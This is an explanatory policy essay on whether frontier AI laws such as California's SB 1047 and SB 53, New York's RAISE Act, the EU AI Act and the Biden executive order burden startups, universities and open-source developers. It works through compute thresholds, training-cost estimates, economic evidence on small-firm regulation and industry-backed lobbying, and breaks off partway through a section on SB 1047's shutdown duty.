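# Startups, academics and open-source developers in the case against frontier AI rules

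## Whom frontier AI rules cover, and how a small developer could be affected

Frontier AI rules are laws and bills that put safety or transparency duties on the developers of the most advanced AI models. Opponents often argue that these rules would harm startups, academics or open-source hobbyists (the "small-developer argument"). In August 2024, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that California's bill SB 1047 would hurt universities and "little tech" in particular. The bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train, or expensive modifications of those models. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), no known model had passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024.

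That exemption answers only part of Li's complaint. Universities build on open models from large companies, and she also feared that the bill would restrict the supply of these models. Whether a rule affects a small developer therefore depends on how developers make and share models.

### Models, training and thresholds

A language model consists largely of parameters, billions of numbers that developers adjust step by step until the model predicts text well. The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes measures the computing, or "compute", used to train the model. Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. Lawmakers therefore took an interest in the number of operations as a way to estimate a model's capability before anyone has tested it. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and most legislation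 defines it as a model trained with more than some number of operations.

Developers usually train a model in at least two stages. Pre-training takes most of the compute and gives the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specially chosen set of data to improve particular abilities, such as mathematics or following instructions. In the three model families that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, fine-tuning took less than a tenth of the compute of the original training. Developers can also save compute through distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one and gives it much of the larger model's ability. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related ways of reusing a model reduce the compute needed by up to about tenfold.

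Small developers can use these techniques largely because some companies release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A graduate student who can't afford pre-training can fine-tune such a model over a weekend. In policy debates, the student is called a downstream developer and the fine-tuned model a derivative model.

Frontier AI rules use thresholds to determine who has to comply. A compute threshold is a number of training operations, such as the 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. A cost threshold is an amount spent on training computation, such as the $100 million in SB 1047. A revenue threshold is an amount of annual company revenue, such as the $500 million above which frontier developers face heavier duties under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*).

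*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), starts its case for thresholds from the principle that duties should match the risk and that the organisations that bear them should have the resources to comply. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had asked a group of scholars for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, and Li was one of the three who led the work. Other fields of law already use thresholds. American labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping, and banking law reserves its closest supervision for banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

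Bommasani and colleagues mainly advise lawmakers to choose a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule. If lawmakers want to encourage young startups, they can exempt companies by head count or revenue. If they want to prevent misuse of a dangerous capability, they should look at how the model performs in tests for that capability. But the researchers advise against ordinary measures of company size for AI, because a small company, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build an influential and possibly risky model. They add that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by head count, while a size threshold could catch a huge firm in another industry that is only trying AI out.

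Every threshold involves a trade-off, because the one that best protects small companies is also the one most likely to miss a small company with a dangerous model.

A small developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, so it knows in advance whether a compute threshold will require it to comply. Test results are available only after the model exists, and user numbers only after release. But compute is a poor measure of risk because it leaves out how widely people use a model, as well as the growing share of computing used to answer questions rather than to train the model. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute, if at all, as an easy-to-apply first filter, and they want lawmakers to be able to replace it with another measure as well as update the threshold.

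### What it costs to cross a compute threshold

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of a real training run waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they reach 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million. A run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million.

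These sums cover the rent for one successful run, but not salaries, data or failed experiments. A laboratory with 100 H100s running day and night would also need about 79 years to reach 10^26 operations.

A common objection to fixed compute thresholds is that this price will fall, so a threshold that at first covers only the largest companies will cover many startups a few years later. The table repeats the calculation at other rental prices. The H100 prices up to March 2026 are for one-year contracts and come from two publications by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm: *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The 2023 figure is the midpoint of a range. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* also gives the April price of the B200, a newer Nvidia chip. The November prices are the implied rents in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price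 Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), a different measure, so small differences between rows mean little. For the B200, the calculation uses Nvidia's rating of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, again at 40%.

| Chip and date | Rent per hour | Cost of 10^25 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, first half of 2023 | $3.05 | $21 million | $212 million |
| H100, October 2025 | $1.70 | $12 million | $118 million |
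| H100, March 2026 | $2.35 | $16 million | $163 million |
| B200, April 2026 | $3.68 | $11 million | $114 million |
| H100, late November 2026 | $2.95 | $20 million | $205 million |
| B200, late November 2026 | $9.52 | $29 million | $294 million |

Until the autumn of 2025 the objection looked right, because the cost of crossing the 10^26 threshold on the same chip had fallen by more than 40% in under three years. Chip rents then began to rise. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to a surge in demand, from coding agents and open models among other things, and to more expensive memory, which raised the price of new servers and led some operators to delay building. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes a year in which chip rents rose while the price of using AI models plunged. Training a model therefore became more expensive for a company even as buying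 access to someone else's became cheaper.

A B200 does more than twice the work of an H100, and at April rents it was the cheapest chip in the table for reaching 10^26. By late November it rented for more than three times as much as an H100 and had lost that advantage. Faster chips make a fixed threshold cheaper to cross only if the supply of chips keeps up with demand, and for much of 2026 it didn't. The B200 may regain its advantage. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers.

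A startup with $10 million to spend on a single run could afford 10^26 operations only after the price had dropped fourteenfold from the $2 example. If the price halved every two years, that would take nearly eight years. A run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million at the $2 price, which is already close to the startup's budget. The worry about ageing thresholds is therefore much stronger against Europe's number than against the American one.

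Better algorithms have the opposite effect. As developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, more capable models fall below a fixed threshold, including those of small developers. To keep covering these models, a regulator would have to lower the threshold or change how it counts operations. Pistillo and Villalobos propose changing the count to allow for the tenfold saving when a developer reuses an existing model. Applied in full, that would treat a model distilled with 10^25 operations, for perhaps $14 million, like one trained with 10^26. A revision like this is a greater risk to a startup than cheaper chips are.

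Universities are still below both thresholds. One of the largest known academic training runs produced Apertus, an open model that ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in 2025. Its makers trained the 70-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 6 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $9 million on the assumptions of the first example. That is about a sixteenth of 10^26 but more than half of 10^25, so a somewhat larger successor would cross the lower threshold.

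A hobbyist's fine-tune uses far less compute. Suppose a hobbyist downloads a model with 8 billion parameters and trains it on 10 million tokens of text three times over. The same rule gives about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, which takes one hour on one H100 and costs $2 in rent. The hobbyist would have to do this 70 million times to reach 10^26 operations.

All of this assumes that the law counts only the operations the hobbyist adds. SB 53 counts the original training run together with later modifications, as Gluck notes. If the starting model was already above the threshold, someone has to decide whether the modified copy is a new frontier model and whose it is. That depends on how the law is drafted, so calculating rental costs won't settle it.

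### Four possibilities for a small developer

The duty may fall on a small developer immediately, either because the definitions are careless or because the company really has trained a very large model. Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer below the revenue threshold still has to publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model. New York exempts universities for academic research, but California does not. On the figures above, this difference has little practical effect so far, since a university would need to train a model sixteen times the size of Apertus to be affected.

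A small developer that isn't covered now could be covered later because computing gets cheaper, the firm grows, or a regulator changes the threshold. Growth is the weakest complaint of the three, because a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue is no longer small and is meant to be covered. Changes to the threshold are a more serious concern, and much depends on who can make them. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold itself, and New York's law gives regulators direct power to make rules. In California, a state department may only recommend new definitions to the legislature. California's arrangement gives a startup more certainty about whether it will be covered in five years, but the law adapts more slowly to the technology.

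Third, the rule could affect a small developer indirectly, through liability, contracts or a supplier that withdraws a model. If a law made a large company liable for what others do with modified copies of its open-weight model, the company might stop releasing its models or write licence terms that pass the risk on to users. Either response could cause serious problems for a startup that had built its product on the model, even though the law itself placed no duty on the startup. Exempting the startup wouldn't help, because the duty falls on the large company. Changing the large company's obligations would help, and Bommasani and colleagues make a related suggestion, that lawmakers may want different duties for the original developer and for someone downstream who modifies the model.

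Indirect harm is the easiest kind to claim but also the hardest to check, because companies withdraw models and tighten licences for commercial reasons too. To make a convincing case, a critic needs to name a supplier and identify a provision that would change what that supplier does.

Finally, a law may not affect small developers at all. If it covers only developers who spend $100 million on a training run, counts only their own operations and leaves the supply of open models unchanged, it does not affect the hobbyist with the $2 fine-tune.

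### When a small developer stands in front of a large one

Large AI companies and their investors have their own reasons to dislike frontier AI rules, and a struggling startup attracts more sympathy than a company with billions in revenue. "Shielding" here means using an argument about small developers that would mainly benefit large ones if it succeeded. Three questions help to detect it.

Whether a speaker's example was already exempt depends on the bill's text on the day the speaker made the argument, because bills change from month to month and a fair criticism in March can be out of date by July. An exempt developer could also be affected indirectly. The universities in Li's example were exempt as developers of models but possibly exposed as users of them.

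It matters whether someone who cites small developers is asking for a wider exemption or for the whole rule to be dropped. A higher threshold or a clear exclusion for fine-tuners would help the developers they cite. Defeating the bill would also free the few companies that would have had most of its duties, and they would gain far more than a startup that had none.

If opponents of a bill cite its effect on small companies, and still cite it after lawmakers add a $100 million threshold to exempt those companies, that effect was probably not their main reason for opposing the bill.

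An argument can fail on all three counts and still be honest. Some people work from an old draft, or from a colleague's summary of one. Others have read the exemption and don't trust it to last, which is a reasonable fear where a regulator can change who qualifies on its own authority. Someone may think the rule is bad for everybody and use the example an audience will care about most, as campaigners on every side do. It can also be sensible to oppose a whole bill on behalf of small developers if the provision that hurts them, such as liability for modified models, is so central that no exemption could remove it. The three questions can be used to identify who would have gained from the change a speaker wanted, but showing bad faith would take other evidence, such as who paid for the campaign, or a speaker's private acknowledgment of an exemption they publicly denied.

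## Before 2024: small firms in earlier regulatory fights, Europe's AI Act and the Biden order

The claim that rules hurt small firms most is much older than frontier AI, and economists have had decades of other regulation to test it on. It rests on fixed costs, the compliance costs that are the same whatever the company's size. A firm of ten people needs someone to read the law, write the policies and set up the records about as much as a firm of ten thousand does. If that work costs $200,000 a year, it equals 20% of a $1 million payroll but 0.02% of a $1 billion payroll.

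### What economists found about firm size

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their own financial controls, and larger companies must also have an outside auditor vouch for the assessment. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, cites a survey in which companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on the internal work. Companies above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million, so the cost grew far more slowly than revenue. GAO also found that audit fees at 98 companies rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost their exemption from the auditor's check, though the sample is too small to represent all public companies.

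Across the American economy, the smallest firms spend a smaller share of their wage bill on compliance than mid-sized or the largest firms do, although fixed costs alone would make their share the largest. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely they relate to regulation. They used federal data on about 1.2 million workplaces to estimate how much of each firm's wage bill went on such tasks between 2002 and 2014. The average was between 1.3% and 3.3%, depending on how broadly they defined compliance. The share rose with size until about 500 employees and then fell. Mid-sized firms' share was 47% above that of the smallest firms and 18% above that of the largest, so the largest firms' share was still about a quarter above that of the smallest.

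Trebbi and colleagues link the fall beyond 500 employees to fixed costs, since a big firm can hand the work to specialists. They link the rise before it to the many laws that spare small firms. This suggests that exemptions work, which is good news for anyone drafting a frontier AI rule. But the figures cover only wages and equipment at existing firms. They omit companies that were never founded, as well as outside lawyers and the one-time cost of learning a rule, which would burden a startup most. On this evidence, the main concern is a firm that has just outgrown its exemption and has few people to share the work. In frontier AI, that would be a company with perhaps a few hundred staff training its first very large model.

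An exemption also gives firms a reason to stay under the limit. A French company takes on extra duties when it hires its fiftieth worker, including a works council, a health and safety committee and monthly reports on its labour contracts. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a spike of firms with exactly 49 workers and a sharp drop at 50. Of the firms with 49 workers, 12% stayed at that size for two years running, compared with 4% of those with 47.

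To estimate the cost of the duties, the three economists assumed that firm sizes would otherwise follow a smooth curve, and looked for the extra cost that would explain the dent. In their model, a firm with *n* workers at wage *w* pays *wn* for its labour up to 49 workers and *τwn + F* above that, where *τ* captures the extra cost per worker and *F* is a fixed cost. Their main estimate of *τ* was 1.023, or a 2.3% tax on labour. *F* came out negative, so hiring the fiftieth worker cost a firm, beyond the wage, only about a fifth of one worker's yearly pay, which is apparently enough to keep some firms from growing.

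Garicano and colleagues calculate that the arrangement raises the exempt French firms' profits by about 7% if wages can fall freely, because larger firms hire fewer people, which lowers wages for everyone. An exempt AI startup could expect the same benefit only if a safety rule made the big laboratories hire noticeably fewer researchers, which a duty to publish reports is unlikely to do. The French study therefore supports the worry about growth, but it is not evidence that a rule harms the firms it exempts.

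American companies treated the Sarbanes-Oxley limit in a similar way. Regulators repeatedly postponed Section 404 for companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared these companies with somewhat larger ones, before the law and after the first postponement. The companies under the limit began to invest less and pay out more cash to shareholders. They also released more bad news in the quarter ending on the day their size was measured, which would have lowered their share price that day.

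A developer can stay under a compute threshold of 10^26 operations by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^25. The developer gives up a little performance, and the government learns nothing about a model almost as capable as one the rule covers.

Exemptions also give up some of the protection the rule was meant to provide. GAO examined 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts, and 73% of the exempt ones reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses in them, against 59% of the others. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimates that disclosure and governance rules cost the median American public company 4.1% of its market value, but finds that rising regulatory costs explain only a small fraction of the fall in the number of public companies.

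A rule can also harm small firms through their customers. The best evidence of this comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that made them look like a user in France. They recorded which outside companies supplied each site with advertising, visitor statistics and other services.

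A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained most. By the end of the year, both changes had disappeared in the market as a whole, but advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group for the later months, so their evidence for the jump in the first week is stronger than their evidence for the recovery. They also had no data on prices, so they can't tell whether the sites ended up paying more.

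An exemption from the paperwork would not have saved a small supplier whose customers left because a well-known supplier felt legally safer. A bank choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a developer with a published safety policy over a startup, even if the law places no duties on the startup. But under GDPR, the websites themselves risked fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue over how they and their suppliers handled personal data. A frontier AI rule that places duties only on the developer gives the bank much less reason to switch. The GDPR result is therefore better evidence against rules that spread liability to customers than against rules that require reports from the largest developers.

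### Small-business groups with large backers

Large companies recognized the political appeal of small ones well before AI policy took shape. The Connected Commerce Council (2020), a Washington lobbying group, wrote to a House antitrust subcommittee on behalf of "more than 10,000 small business members". Axios' *Small business holds key to tech's antitrust fate* (2021) reported that the group received money from Amazon and Google, which were then fighting antitrust bills in Congress.

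In early 2022 a Politico reporter contacted 70 of the roughly 5,000 businesses in the council's membership directory, and 61 said they were not members. One listed company, Zeacon, competes with Google and Facebook, according to Politico's *Group backed by tech giants claims thousands of members*. The council's director, Rob Retzlaff, replied that every business in the directory had signed up for something, such as an event or a mailing list, on a form whose terms mentioned membership. He also asked whether anyone in Congress would consult small businesses about antitrust law if groups like his didn't exist.

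Some members knew what they had joined. Alan Meyer, who sells popcorn in Illinois, told Politico that he was "sorry" about the source of the money but that small businesses couldn't pay for advocacy themselves. That's a fair point, so a large company's funding doesn't by itself discredit a small-business group. It matters more whether the members know what they are supporting and who would gain if they won. The main antitrust bill would have stopped the largest platforms from discriminating against rivals. It placed no duties on a popcorn seller, who could lose only if the platforms responded by making their services worse. The bill's defeat would have been worth a great deal to Amazon and Google, and would have hurt Zeacon.

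Google turned to the council again in 2025, over a California bill that would make web browsers offer a setting to stop websites from sharing personal data. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025) reports that Google emailed small businesses, asking them to sign the council's petition and warning that the bill would damage their online advertising. Google had taken no public position, and the bill's author learned of the email from reporters. The council responded that small business owners were "deeply concerned" about finding customers.

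They may well have been, since an advertiser who knows less about people has a harder time reaching the right ones. But before the final vote, the bill's author delayed it until 2027 and added protection from liability for browser companies. He told The Markup only that he had taken input from "colleagues and stakeholders". The delay might help a shop that buys advertisements, but the liability protection helps browser makers.

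Engine lobbies for startups, but its role as their advocate has been disputed. The Intercept's *An Advocacy Group for Startups Is Funded by Google* (2018) describes a report on the group, whose three founders had all worked at Google. One of Google's rivals had paid for the report.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the AI Act

In the negotiations over Europe's AI Act, the companies making the small-developer argument built models themselves. The European Commission had proposed the act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI, with the heaviest duties for uses such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, many legislators wanted to cover the underlying models too. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version with duties for the makers of all foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. Developers would have had to assess and reduce risks, document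 their models and register them in an EU database. The text had no compute threshold and also covered open-source models.

Small European developers had good reason to object to that draft. Mistral, which former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers had founded in Paris that spring, released its first open-weight model in September. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, was Germany's best-known developer of language models. Both wanted the law to regulate products and uses instead of models, and both had influence with their governments. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder.

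In October 2023 the negotiators moved towards a tiered law that would place the heavier duties only on the most capable models. This largely addressed the complaint about small developers. The following month, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models altogether and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, initially without penalties.

The change the three governments wanted would have helped OpenAI and Google most, since their models were the most likely to land in the top tier. But Mistral also had its own reasons to want it. The negotiators had not settled how to decide which models were the most capable, and a company that meant to compete with OpenAI had to expect to end up in the same tier. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly complained about the lack of a clear test. A high threshold would have addressed his complaint,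 and self-regulation for everybody went much further than Mistral's size could justify.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 and kept the tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The Commission said at the time that GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini exceeded this threshold. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

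Open-source developers got a partial exemption. If they publish a model's parameters under a free licence, they don't have to provide the documentation or the information for downstream companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption doesn't cover models classed as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also place smaller models in that class, and it later had to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on duties of their own.

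On 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after the member states' ambassadors had approved the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would sell Mistral's models through its cloud service and invest €15 million. That day Mistral also released Mistral Large, its most capable model so far, without publishing its parameters. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the act, said the talk of European champions seemed to have been a front for American technology companies. Mensch replied that Mistral was still independent and committed to open-weight models, and asked for patience because the company had only 1,500 H100 chips.

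The small size of Microsoft's investment supports Mensch on the question of independence. Investors led by a16z had put €385 million into Mistral in December, at a valuation of about $2 billion, and at that price Microsoft's money would have bought less than 1% of the company. Britain's competition authority decided in May 2024 that the partnership didn't qualify for a merger investigation. The February deal also doesn't show that Microsoft was involved in the lobbying of the previous autumn. The critics had a stronger case on open source, because Mistral had asked legislators to protect European open models, and its best model was now closed and on sale through an American company's cloud.

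Mistral was near the threshold for the upper tier within a year of its founding, so its worry about being covered was sound. Mensch's 1,500 chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, would need a little over six months to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that Mistral Large had cost less than €20 million (about $22 million) to train, and 10^25 operations cost about $21 million at the H100 rents of early 2023. Mistral also had close to half a billion euros in funding and a model it had built to rival GPT-4, so it was no longer the kind of small developer that most people picture.

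### The Biden order and the open-source letter

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report to the government on their plans for training very large models, their measures to protect the models' parameters and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order did not require companies to hold a licence or to get approval before releasing a model.

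Four days later a16z published a letter to the president. Its signatories included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, the largest American developer of open-weight models. They argued that open source keeps software safe and prevents a few companies from controlling AI. They also objected that the order's definition of the models it covered was too broad and would force smaller companies to meet requirements suited to the largest. This complaint fitted a wider suspicion that the big laboratories wanted rules in order to burden their rivals.

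The reporting duty depended on the number of operations used to train a model, so it was narrower than the order's definition of a covered model suggested. That definition described models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at dangerous tasks, and the largest version of Meta's open model Llama 2 had 70 billion. But Meta trained that version on 2 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. A startup that fine-tuned it would have added almost none. Even Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, stayed below the threshold, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations by Meta's own count. For general-purpose models, the order as written applied neither to the startups nor, for the time being, to the largest open models they built on.

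The signatories had a better case about possible future restrictions. The Commerce Department could change the technical conditions without a vote in Congress. The order also required the department to study open-weight models and recommend a policy, and nobody could know in November 2023 whether it would recommend restrictions. In July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency advised against them for the time being and proposed monitoring the risks instead.

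The order did reach small companies in biology. Its threshold for biological models was 10^23 operations, which cost about $212,000 at early 2023 prices for rented computing power, an amount many biotechnology startups could afford. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, released ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations, ten times that threshold. Meta's largest language model stayed well below the general threshold. The order only required companies above the thresholds to report, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

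## February to June 2024: the first drafts of California's SB 1047 and their real risks for small developers

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, three months after the Biden order. The bill used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations but went well beyond its reporting requirement. It barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and let California's attorney general sue those who did.

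The first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no cost or revenue threshold and no exemption for universities. Wiener still meant to spare small companies. In an open letter quoted in *From the New World*, a newsletter by the bill's critic Brian Chau, he wrote that startups should "continue innovating unimpeded". On 21 May, the Senate voted 32 to 1 for a version dated 16 May, which still had no cost threshold. Both texts could have affected small developers, though mostly a few years later and less directly than the loudest critics claimed.

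### The duties and the exemption from them

The bill focused on "hazardous capabilities". A model had one if it could help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or cause at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered models that could do $500 million of damage by committing crimes on their own, and other threats of similar severity. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

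The February text required a developer to determine, before training a covered model, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such a capability. A developer that could do so filed a certificate under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. This was called a positive safety determination. By May it had become an optional "limited duty exemption".

The bill required a developer without the exemption to protect the model's parameters against theft, be able to shut the model down, and write and follow a safety protocol. The developer had to test the model after training and hold back its release while an unreasonable risk remained. After release, it had to send the state a yearly certificate and report any safety incident within 72 hours. Fines could reach 10% of what the developer had spent on the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30%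 for later ones. A small developer would have faced smaller fines, but its testing and paperwork would not have shrunk in proportion. Small companies had the same fixed-cost problem with Sarbanes-Oxley audits.

The bill also included some help for small developers. It would have created a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to widen access for startups and researchers, and a committee to advise on open source. The cluster depended on funding that the legislature had not yet approved.

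Dean Ball, a policy analyst, attacked the bill in the week Wiener introduced it. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". He gave his main reason in an email that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). He argued that developers would have to guarantee that a general-purpose tool had no dangerous use, which nobody can honestly do.

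Ball was wrong about "all" new open models. Meta had trained Llama 3 70B, one of the strongest open models that spring, on about 15 trillion tokens. That took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. The text gave more support to his point about guarantees, because to "exclude the possibility" of something is close to guaranteeing its absence, even with "reasonably" in front. Wiener later replaced the phrase with "reasonable assurance" and added that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

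### Models with similar performance

The February text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that on its own would have exempted small developers for years. But it also covered a model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks, and even one that fell short on one benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability".

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, says the drafters left the words "in 2024" in the bill's definition by mistake. In the May text, those words appeared only in the performance test, where they had a large effect. A model now qualified if its developer used enough computing to expect "similar or greater performance" to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

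That permanently fixed the standard at the 2024 level, while the computing needed to reach it kept falling. Suppose better algorithms cut the necessary operations by a factor of three each year and an H100 still rents for $2 an hour. A developer would need about $140 million of computing to reach the standard in 2024, $46 million in 2025, $15 million in 2026 and $5 million in 2027. A startup with $10 million for a single run would come under the bill after about two and a half years, as would a university with the budget for a model the size of Apertus. If better algorithms only halved the necessary operations each year, the startup would come under the bill after nearly four years. Cheaper chips would shorten both periods.

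A small developer would also have had trouble telling whether the bill covered its model. It could count operations before training began, but the performance test required it to predict how its model would compare with a 10^26-operation model of 2024. No model of that size was known by the end of that year, so the developer would have had no reference model to benchmark. The largest Llama 3.1 model used more than a third as much computing, and lawyers could have disagreed about whether that was similar enough.

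Chau went further and said that a model could meet the test on any one of several unspecified benchmarks, so a narrow model with a single high score might qualify. The May text does not support this, because it referred to benchmarks of "general performance". But Jeremy Howard, who runs the small AI laboratory Answer.AI, was right that the definition was too wide. In his submission to the bill's authors, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), he argued that the definition could catch well-meaning developers of useful models, and that the duties and fees would make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

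The first of supporters' two replies was that no small developer was close to the bill's threshold. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* pointed out that no open model then available came close, except possibly the large Llama model that Meta was still training. That was true in May 2024, but it doesn't answer the complaint about whom the bill might cover by 2027.

The exemption was the better reply to concerns about small developers. A developer could claim it if its model was no more capable than one that already had an exemption. The largest companies would presumably go on to certify models far stronger than any from 2024, and a startup could then cite one of those and file a short certificate. A developer who claimed the exemption by honest mistake could report the error within 30 days of finishing training and stop using the model until it complied.

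This would have worked well if the strongest models had turned out to be harmless. Otherwise the startup depended on what its biggest competitors chose to file. If OpenAI had carried out the full duties and never asked for an exemption, no one else could have used its model as a comparison. The bill also allowed a comparison with a model it did not cover, but this could not help a startup whose model was covered because of the performance test, since a model weaker than an uncovered one would not have met that test. With no exempt model to compare with, the startup would have had to carry out all the duties during training and test its model afterwards to get out of them.

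The California Chamber of Commerce found a further problem with the exemption, a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer had to judge a model's abilities before training it but could learn them only by training it. The Chamber concluded that the bill prevented companies from training frontier models altogether. That was an exaggeration, since a developer could skip the early exemption and accept the full duties. Those duties were an expense for a large company, but they might well have stopped a university from training the model.

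### Responsibility for what others did to a model

If someone downloaded and fine-tuned Llama, the bill treated the result as a derivative model and placed the duties on Meta. The bill's definition of a developer also excluded anyone who built an application on someone else's model. A student who fine-tuned a model for $2 therefore had no duties under any version of the bill, as Asterisk correctly noted.

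The bill set no limit on how much further training a model could receive and still count as a derivative of the original. Only an "entirely independently trained" model did not count as one. A company could have taken a covered open model, trained it further with ten times the original computing power and produced something far more capable, and the first developer would still have been responsible. The bill required that developer to take reasonable steps to stop people from turning its model into one that caused a catastrophe, and to withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone would do so.

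The first drafts of SB 1047 would have affected small developers through Meta, whose published models they built on. Meta could watch for abuse of a closed model running on its own servers, but not of a model that other people had downloaded, and those people could cheaply remove its safety training. A cautious lawyer might therefore have advised Meta to stop publishing its largest models. This was the strongest form of the small-developer argument in the spring of 2024, and an exemption for startups would not have resolved it, because the bill would still have applied to Meta.

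Supporters answered that the bill required reasonable care, and that a company should not publish a model that anyone can cheaply turn into a weapon. That answer is persuasive if such a model exists, but critics mostly doubted that one would exist soon. They feared that companies would hold back harmless models to avoid having to defend them in court. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about how dangerous the next generation of models would be.

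The two flaws were worst in combination. By 2027 a university might have trained an open model for $5 million that met the performance test, making the university the original developer of a covered model. It would then have been responsible for whatever a much richer company later built on the model.

Critics also overstated the risks. In From the New World, Chau imagined a criminal using a model to write emails that link to malware. Because a derivative model included a model combined with other software, he argued, the model's developer could be liable. But the harm would still have had to reach the bill's scale, such as $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, and be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. Ordinary fraud would have met neither condition. The bill did have a related weakness, which was that it compared each model with a world that had no covered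 models. A developer therefore could not defend itself by showing that a rival's covered model would have been just as useful to the criminal.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued by contrast that the bill favoured the largest companies by exempting derivative models. A startup that built on Meta's Llama had no duties, while one that trained its own model from scratch might have many. This was a fair criticism of the May text, because the performance test would eventually have covered startups that trained their own models, giving them a reason to use Meta's models instead of competing with them.

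### The shutdown duty

From the start of training, a developer without an exemption had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The February text defined this as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer "within custody, control, or possession of a person".

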